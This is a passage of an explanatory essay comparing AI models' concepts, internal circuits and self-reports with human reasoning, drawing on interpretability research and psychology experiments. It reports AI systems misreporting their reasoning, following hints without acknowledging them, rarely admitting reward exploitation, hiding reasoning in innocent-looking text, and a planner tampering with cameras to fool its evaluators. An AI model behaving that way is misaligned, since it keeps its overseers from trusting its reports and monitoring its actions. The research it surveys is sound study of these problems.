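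Most of this evidence compares networks with one another, and networks could converge on concepts that people don't have. But in one example, programs that learned about colours from text and programs that learned from pictures both arranged colours roughly as people perceive them.

Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when the representations are unrelated. Larger networks can use longer lists of numbers, which produce more accidental similarity, and can have more layers, which offer more pairs from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. The correction reduced the correlation between the language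 models' ability and a standard measure of similarity in overall arrangement from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More able models' representations were therefore more alike in which things are close together, but there was little sign that their overall arrangements were converging.

Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that the original test used only 1,024 pictures, so two models might pick the same neighbour because nothing closer was available. When they searched among 15 million pictures, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars to choose from, a vision model may pick one in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make. Scores fell much less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. Longer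 captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. This is a serious limitation for medicine, where a diagnosis may depend on small differences between two moles.

Size may also matter less than Huh and colleagues supposed. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million weights that matched vision models better than a language model with 72 billion (0.184 against 0.154). The smaller model was trained by a different method, on text that accompanied web images. In their earlier work on human judgements, Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that training mattered more than size.

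The best evidence for convergence comes from an experiment that altered a network while it was running. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the change to a model's internal numbers that would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to find a single rotation that turned one model's changes into another's, and tested it on words they had left out. They took the difference between the changes for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned only from text, rotated it, and added it to the internal numbers of a second model as it processed a photograph of a dog. The second model then answered that the picture showed an elephant.

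The method also worked with image classifiers that had never been trained on text. The two networks in the lizard example are related in a similar way, with the same arrangement in different coordinates. This experiment is harder to dismiss as an accidental correlation, because the rotated change had to have the right effect in a model it didn't come from. But dogs and elephants are broad categories, and Koepke and colleagues also found that broad categories are shared.

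All these networks learned from photographs, labels or sentences that people produced, so their agreement could come from the training material rather than from the structure of the world.

### Concepts that may not translate

If a machine's concepts differ from ours, someone has to translate them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats this translation as an open problem. ARC describes the main difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

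*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show. A planning program uses the predictions to choose actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that the footage looks fine while something terrible happens. The model may have to represent the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but a person who sees only the footage wouldn't know about it.

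Training the model to answer questions about what is happening may not solve the problem, because people can grade only the answers they can check. If they judge by the footage, a model that gives the answers a viewer would believe will score higher than one that reports the tampering. The problem is harder if the model has nothing that corresponds to "tampering" and represents events in terms that people have never needed. ARC's report analyses the difficulty and proposes approaches, but it isn't evidence that current systems have concepts nobody could translate.

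### The test case of chess

DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. If it has concepts that human players use, it can't have copied them from human play, so it is a better test of convergence than networks trained on human pictures and text.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used a method called probing to look for human concepts in the program. To probe for king safety, for example, a researcher records the network's internal numbers for many positions and separately calculates how safe the king is in each. She then fits a simple formula that predicts king safety from the internal numbers, and tests it on new positions. If the predictions are accurate, the network contains information about king safety. McGrath and colleagues probed for a broad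 range of concepts in different layers and at different stages of training, and concluded that AlphaZero acquires human chess knowledge as it learns.

This supports Wentworth's hypothesis in one small domain. It also makes explanation more feasible because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, people would have trouble understanding a faithful explanation that used concepts unlike any of theirs. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network. AlphaZero might represent king safety without giving it the weight a human player would, or without using it at all when choosing a particular move.

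AlphaZero also seems to have learned things that people didn't know. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's games contained features absent from human games. They then searched its internal representations for new concepts, using its training history to select complex positions. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it and it was absent from human play.

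Four of the world's top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts and did better on such positions afterwards. People can therefore learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts, though with only four players it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from practice. The players were also experts who learned from examples, and a patient could hardly do the same before deciding whether to accept a diagnosis.

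Schut and colleagues suggest that the players and the program also had different aims. AlphaZero's training rewards it for evaluating positions accurately, assuming perfect play by both sides. A human player knows she will make mistakes, and may reasonably prefer a position that is easier to handle. So she may understand AlphaZero's concept and still choose a different move.

It is also unusually easy in chess to check whether a new concept is any good, because a grandmaster can play the idea out and see who wins. A radiologist who learned to see an unfamiliar pattern that a network relied on would need many patients' later medical records to find out whether it was a sign of cancer or something like surgical ink.

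## Whether networks take the steps that people take

A network can contain information about king safety without using it to choose a move. To learn how a network gets from a chess position to a move, or from a scan to a diagnosis, researchers look for a *circuit*, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Someone who puts herself in a machine's place is guessing at the steps it takes as well as the concepts it has.

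### Finding a circuit

A language model that completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it may have reached the same answer through a direct association between Dallas and Austin, learned from texts that mention both.

To find out, researchers first look for parts of the network that seem to encode Texas while the model processes the sentence. They then switch those parts off, which is called ablation, or replace their activity with the activity that stands for California. If the model reaches its answer through Texas, the replacement should make it say "Sacramento", but if it relies on a direct association, it should still say "Austin".

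The prediction has to be specific, because damage to many parts of a network can spoil an answer, including parts that don't carry out the step being tested. A change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is much harder to explain as general damage than a change from "Austin" to nonsense.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose which parts to alter by using attribution graphs, which partly trace the intermediate steps from a prompt to a response. The model did say "Sacramento" after the change, so it was using Texas as a step. They also found signs of a direct route from Dallas to Austin at the same time. People probably use both routes too, since someone who grew up in Dallas hardly needs to think about which state it is in.

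### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the whole procedure used by a much smaller network. It was a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and its only task was modular addition, in which totals wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The network's task used a loop of 113 numbers, so 55 + 71 gave 13 (126 minus 113). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the network was trained only on examples and was never given the rules of addition.

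The network turned each number into a rotation. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is a turn of 270° and 5 is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which points to 2. The network represents a rotation by its cosine and sine, and combines two rotations with an identity from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle for each step, which is 30° on the clock. For 9 and 5, the right-hand side is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. A similar identity gives the sine.

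The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as undoing the rotation by c and checking whether it matches. If c is right, only full turns remain, and the cosine is 1, its highest value. On the clock, c = 2 leaves an angle of 30° × 12 = 360°, which scores 1, while c = 3 leaves 330°, which scores 0.87.

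That is uncomfortably close to 1, and on a loop of 113 numbers the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several rotations at different speeds and adds up the scores. Suppose the clock has a second hand that moves 150° for each hour:

| Candidate answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
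| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The best wrong answer now gets only half the score of the right one. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight speeds in their networks. They confirmed the procedure by examining the weights and removing particular speeds from the networks' activity. If the account is right, the networks should need those few speeds and no others.

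Before it learned to add this way, the network memorised its training examples, getting those right but failing on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rose sharply, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation circuit had been growing gradually before the improvement appeared, and that the network discarded the memorised answers afterwards. So the network first resembled Block's lookup machine and later calculated its answers, and its score on the training examples was perfect in both periods.

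People can follow this procedure, but someone adding five hours to nine o'clock would count forward or subtract 12 from 14 rather than score all twelve hours. Networks also differ from one another. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that a network's random starting weights determine which speeds it ends up using. Other researchers obtained qualitatively different mechanisms by changing the training settings, though *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that a single abstract procedure unites them. Whether two of these networks add in the same way depends on how finely one describes what they do, as with Marr's levels.

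### Adding 36 and 59

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other handled only the last digits, using what was in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two routes gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

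The researchers also asked the model how it got the answer. It described column addition: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The circuit did not work this way. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to add by whatever method best predicted the sums in its training text.

The model's account is a good justification, because anyone can check that carrying the 1 gives 95. But it fails as an explanation, because carrying the 1 played no part in how the model got its answer, much as the debt played no part in the bank's decision. A user who relied on the account would wrongly think that the model adds the way the column machine in the earlier example does.

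Mistakes might not show a psychologist that Haiku adds differently from a machine that works column by column. If the column machine failed to carry, it would print 85 instead of 95. Haiku would also print 85 if its estimate was ten too low but its last digit was right. A psychologist who saw only that error could easily conclude that Haiku had failed to carry.

### Rules of thumb and symbols

Arithmetic inside language models can be more of a patchwork than Haiku's two fairly simple routes. Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), located the circuits that several language models use for basic arithmetic and examined individual neurons (units) in them. They found crude rules rather than a general method or a table of memorised sums. Each important neuron responds to some pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron, which they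 classified as responding to results between 4 and 6, raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005".

No single rule is enough to give the answer, but several together can be. Suppose that, for 36 + 59, one rule favours answers between 90 and 100, another favours answers that end in 5, and a third favours odd numbers. All three favour 95, and fewer favour any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics", and found that it accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

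Someone who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length, including ones she has never seen before. A model that relies on a bag of heuristics would presumably do worse on problems that few of its rules covered, and nobody could tell from its correct answers which problems those were. But adults also use shortcuts, such as recalling that 6 + 9 is 15 or making rough estimates to catch mistakes. The difference may be that people can fall back on a general method when their shortcuts fail.

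A different task gave a very different result. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, picks up an abstract rule from examples. Taylor Webb, a co-author, had earlier defended GPT-3's ability to solve analogies. Given "lamp fish lamp, tree cup tree, door ring", the model should continue with "door", because the third word in each group repeats the first.

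Yang and colleagues found three stages, each carried out by a type of attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text:

- In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* replace words with variables according to how the words are related. "Lamp fish lamp" and "tree cup tree" both become A B A.
- In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern of variables. After A B A, A B A, A B, the next variable is A.
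- In the late layers, *retrieval heads* look up which word A stands for in the current group, and produce "door".

The middle stage handles only variables, so it doesn't matter whether the words are lamps or doors. This is close to what a person would say she was doing. Some cognitive scientists have long argued that human abstract thought requires symbols, and that neural networks would struggle with it because they lack symbols. Yang and colleagues suggest that their result helps settle this dispute, since the network developed something like symbols without anyone building them in.

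The two findings concern different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. The same model could recognise a pattern by using variables and add numbers with a bag of heuristics. The training material also seems to affect which kind of procedure develops. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes networks trained from scratch on a similar pattern task. Networks that saw few words and few rules relied at first on simple statistics about the words, and developed symbolic mechanisms only after much more training, as in grokking. Differences in the networks' design did not have this effect. One circuit is therefore not enough to conclude that a model reasons like a person in general, or that it never does.

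### Unspoken intermediate steps

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a more general way to read a model's intermediate steps. It relies on the same kind of calculation that Murphy and Brostow used to make a model mistake a dog for an elephant. The researchers, who also work at Anthropic, take the internal numbers at one layer, h, and calculate how a tiny change in them would alter the numbers at the final layer, for the current word and all later ones. They average the result over a thousand texts:

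J = average of (change in final layer / change in h)

J is a large table of numbers called a Jacobian. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. Multiplying h by J, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the model is more likely to output at some point, though not necessarily next. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns of activity that correspond to these words the J-space.

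When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

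Swapping the animals worked only in layers before those where swapping the numbers worked, so the model seems to have used the animal before it had the number, as a person would. This is evidence against the possibility that the pattern for "spider" already contained a trace of the number 8 and that the swap changed the answer directly.

Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 produced a longer chain of intermediate results in its J-space, with 21, 42 and 49 appearing in successively later layers. The 21 is some evidence that the model added 4 and 17 first, since a person could instead multiply first and then add 8, 34 and 7. It doesn't show how the model added them, which could have involved an estimate and a last digit, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model may therefore go through the same intermediate results as a person but reach them in a quite different way.

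### The comparison with a global workspace

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel outside our awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where other processes can use it to speak, plan or reason. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in language models. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

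Much of the evidence comes from comparing tasks that depend on the J-space with tasks that don't. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model said the passage was in French when asked, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must also have represented the language outside the J-space, in a form it could use for writing but not for answering questions.

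People show a similar division when they speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space, which never accounted for more than about 10% of the variation in a layer's internal numbers. When the researchers removed the most active J-space patterns at each word, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues think that the model does not need to hold the steps in the J-space when it writes them down.

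The researchers also acknowledge that language models differ from people in several ways. Activity in the brain can circulate and sustain a thought, whereas a language model's activity passes through the layers once for each word. To think for longer, the model has to write something down and read it back. It can look up anything earlier in the text, while a person's working memory fades within seconds. The J-space consists of words, but people also think in images and movements.

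### Objections and a partial replication

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also note that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four. Later analyses suggested that many of the 25 were variations on the same few ideas, about six in total.

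In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems might be conscious, distinguish three claims. The first is that a model has some representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that those representations form a single connected stream. The third is that the stream works as the theory says the brain's does, by coordinating specialised modules. They find strong evidence for the first claim, suggestive evidence for the second, and little for the modules in the third. They warn that the method picks out patterns because they affect what the model says later, so it's less surprising that these patterns turn out to be widely influential.

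Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, is much more hostile. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026), he calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* summarises his other objections, including that the researchers dropped most of the theory's requirements, keeping only those that naturally come with being able to report something. That last objection is a good reason to be cautious about the word "workspace". It is a weaker objection to the experiments on intermediate steps, because "spider" could have failed to appear, or the swap could have left the answer at 8.

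The most relevant criticism of the evidence for human-like steps comes from Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now runs a team at Google DeepMind. He suggests that a model might name the capital of the country that makes champagne without first inferring France and then recalling Paris. It might pick up a general "Frenchness" from "champagne", separately register that the question asks for a capital, and combine the two into Paris. Swapping France for another country could still change the answer, even though France was never a step, because the swap would also replace the Frenchness.

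Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer. But when he and two students tried to reproduce the results in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The questions may have been too easy for the test to distinguish the two explanations. The experiments on arithmetic and on planning rhymes also failed to replicate, which Nanda thinks could be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. Other results replicated, including some on translation, and he is convinced that models store intermediate results in some shared form. But the evidence that a model goes through a chain of steps as a person would comes mostly from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

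### How much remains unknown

These methods cover only a small part of what large models do. Nanda and colleagues fully worked out how one network adds, but that network could do nothing else. Yang and colleagues described one ability of one model. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs leave out part of the computation. Nobody has a complete list of a model's abilities, so an overall percentage would not mean much.

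The J-space can be read on any text, but according to Anthropic's summary, it isn't involved in most of what a language model does. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will depend on it. The method finds only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express in a single token, and it lists them without showing how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together in the J-space whether the model was counting a spider's legs or reading about eight spiders. As Nanda puts it, the method shows which quantities a model is storing but reveals little about how it calculates them.

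Researchers' knowledge of the steps that people take is no more complete. Dehaene and Naccache write that swapping one thought for another inside a working mind "remains a dream for neuroscientists". To learn how a person adds 36 and 59, researchers have only her behaviour, her own account and fairly coarse measurements of her brain. Dehaene and Naccache think that people can observe their own thinking to some extent, but mostly when it is slow and proceeds one step at a time. The workspace theory is also disputed, so a model that matches the theory may not match a person.

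Comparing a network's steps with a person's is most convincing for tasks like mental arithmetic, where people can describe at least some of what they do. It is much less convincing for a radiologist's first glance at a mammogram, because the steps the radiologist takes are still in dispute.

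## Whether people and models report their own reasoning accurately

People and language models can both misreport how they reached a conclusion. When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, but its circuit had combined an estimate of the sum with the last digit. It would be odd to hold machines to a standard that radiologists and loan officers fail. Psychologists began testing people's accounts of their own reasoning long before anyone tested those of language models.

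### Reasons that people make up

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often cannot observe what influenced their judgements, so when asked for a reason, they infer a plausible cause and report that. On this account, their reports are accurate only when the real cause is obvious.

Part of the evidence came from an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Most could not find the hardest solution until Maier, walking around the room, casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Many said that the idea had just come to them, and even under persistent questioning fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Some had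 also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be no help. All of these people said that the twirling had helped them and that the swinging cord had played no part.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third said the words had probably affected their answers.

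To judge those admissions, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio":

awareness ratio = people who report the influence / people whom the words influenced

Suppose 20 of 100 students say "Tide" after learning the pair, and 10 of 100 who haven't learned it say the same. The pair then influenced about ten students, though nobody knows which ten. If five students report an influence, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 50%. For the eight words in the experiment, this ratio ranged from 0% to 244%, so for some words many more students reported an influence than were probably influenced. Even the students who reported an influence may have been guessing.

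In another experiment, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from their results how often people misreport their reasons for everyday decisions. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

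Because these experiments compare groups, they can't show that any one person's account is false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do so in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure was at most 26% when it included participants who said afterwards that they had noticed something.

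The participants who missed the swap explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones for real choices. Some explanations referred to features that only the face they had not chosen had. Others fitted only the face the participant had chosen, so some trace of the original reason could survive the swap. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the experiment with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall and no more than half of those between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

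So a fluent, confident reason is poor evidence that the speaker knows why she made a choice. This doesn't mean people's ordinary reasons are false. The experimenters created the mismatch, and a choice between two strangers' faces may involve few reasons that anyone could report.

### What the experiments leave open

The stockings experiment has attracted the most criticism. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that shoppers usually look at goods one at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the one before. If the stockings are identical, she will always choose the rightmost pair. She decides by comparing quality, and position affects only the order in which she looks, so she reports her rule correctly when she says that she chose on quality and denies that position mattered. Newell and Shanks compare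 her to someone who looks at a different apartment each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

In a related objection, the philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

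Both objections seem right about what the shopper can know, but they are less help to a listener who needs her choice explained. A shop manager who wants to know why the stockings on the right sell best won't find out from customers' accurate reports about quality. Similarly, even if a radiologist correctly describes how she examined a patient's scan, the patient might want to know whether the scan she read before it influenced her verdict.

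Newer evidence also suggests that people know a good deal about some of their decisions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent, each with nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers separately estimated the weights that best predicted the choices and calculated how closely the two sets agreed.

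The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for choices between films. The researchers had asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average prediction was 0.44. People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had weighed all of them or relied on just one. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, while about 17% would have done so by chance.

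A person might report the weights accurately by noticing a pattern in her own choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to another participant and paid that observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' guesses did, and for films, five times as much.

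This bears on the argument from similarity. Someone who has watched another person make 100 choices is better placed to work out that person's reasons than a patient who merely imagines being the radiologist. If the decider's own account is more accurate than even that observer's, asking for reasons gives a listener something that projection doesn't. However, the conditions favoured accurate reports. The attributes were listed on a screen, the experimenters had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute. A radiologist taking a first glance at a mammogram has no such list, and even among Morris's participants, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

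### The hint test

Researchers test language models in much the way that Nisbett and Wilson tested students with word pairs. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that suggests a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

faithfulness = changed answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint / all answers changed to match the hint

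Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Researchers then ask the same questions again, adding to each that a Stanford professor favours a certain wrong answer. The model switches to the professor's answer on 20 questions, and its chain of thought mentions the professor in 12 of those. Its faithfulness score is 12/20, or 60%. The other 80 questions don't count, even if the model mentioned the professor and rejected the suggestion.

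Some of the 20 switches might have happened without the hint, because a model can give different answers to the same question. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) proposes a simple description of what a hint does to a small reasoning model. It multiplies the odds of the suggested answer and leaves the other answers in the same proportions to one another. Suppose the hint favours C and multiplies its odds by nine:

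| Answer | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 33% |
| B | 20% | 11% |
| C | 10% | 50% |
| D | 10% | 6% |

The odds of C rise from 1:9 to 1:1. But the model would have chosen C 10% of the time without the hint, so the hint may not have caused about a fifth of its C answers. As with the students who said "Tide", nobody can tell which ones. *CRoS* (2026) reduced this problem by using only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint, and by leaving the answers open-ended so that a lucky guess was less likely.

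Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me* how Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts in 2023. Some prompts included worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, and others attributed an answer to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the features.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two models trained to reason at length, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and added six types of hint. Two types appealed to an expert or to an answer the model had supposedly given before, and a third used a visual pattern that pointed to the answer. The other three gave the answer in the question's metadata, in the code of an automatic grader, or as information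 from unauthorised access.

When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness a little, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

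### Why the results vary

Young gave similar hints to 12 models with publicly available weights. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit and therefore easier to mention, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that he may have counted acknowledgements more generously. The last possibility could matter a lot, because Young got very different results when he classified the same answers in two ways. For the main figures, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method searched for certain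 phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and had three models vote on the remaining cases.

| Type of hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Question metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
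| The grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than any other hint by one method, but second least often by the other. Evidently they often mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. Whether that counts as faithful depends on what the reader needs. She can learn from a mention that the hint might have mattered, but not that it did.

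By Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, the models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than social pressure. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness also varies with where and how a cue reaches the model. A single percentage therefore can't measure how honestly a model reports its reasoning.

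Users may also see much less than these figures suggest, because many read only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement. A less suspicious explanation is that the models were asked only to select an option, not to list what influenced them. Under either explanation, a user who reads only the answer usually does not learn about the hint.

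All these tests use planted hints, which might make models look worse than they usually are. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. If it cites length in one case and the location of the source in the other, the arguments probably did not produce the answers. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful.

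### Reasoning that a model has to write down

Critics of the hint test object that models can too easily use its hints without mentioning them. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything about the professor. But if a model can't complete a difficult calculation without writing down intermediate results, its chain of thought will show some of the reasoning that the answer depends on.

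*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared how eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respond to simple hints and to complex ones that a model has to work out before it can use them, such as a calculation whose result identifies the answer. All eleven models followed simple hints, often without disclosing it. For most models, undisclosed use of complex hints fell almost to the level expected without any hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, but it almost always said so. The result extends an earlier finding by Emmons and colleagues, who had tested only Google's Gemini models.

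This should help people catch a model carrying out a complicated plan, but it is less reassuring for the baker whose bank refused her a loan. Her postcode could affect the decision as directly as the professor's opinion affects an exam answer, and a model would not need to write anything down to use it. Many of the influences that people worry about in lending and hiring, such as a name or an address, are equally simple.

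The reply also depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 internally, and a model that can do longer calculations internally will have less need to write them out. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can also hide reasoning in text that looks innocent to a human reader. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability (how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its chain of thought) had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

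Changing the written reasoning is a more direct way to test whether an answer depends on it. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them to see whether the model's answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably not relied on the steps it wrote. How much the reasoning mattered varied considerably from task to task. But even when an answer depends on the written steps, something not in the written reasoning may have determined which steps the model wrote, just as the shopper's route along the table affected which stockings she judged best.

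### What models can report about their internal states

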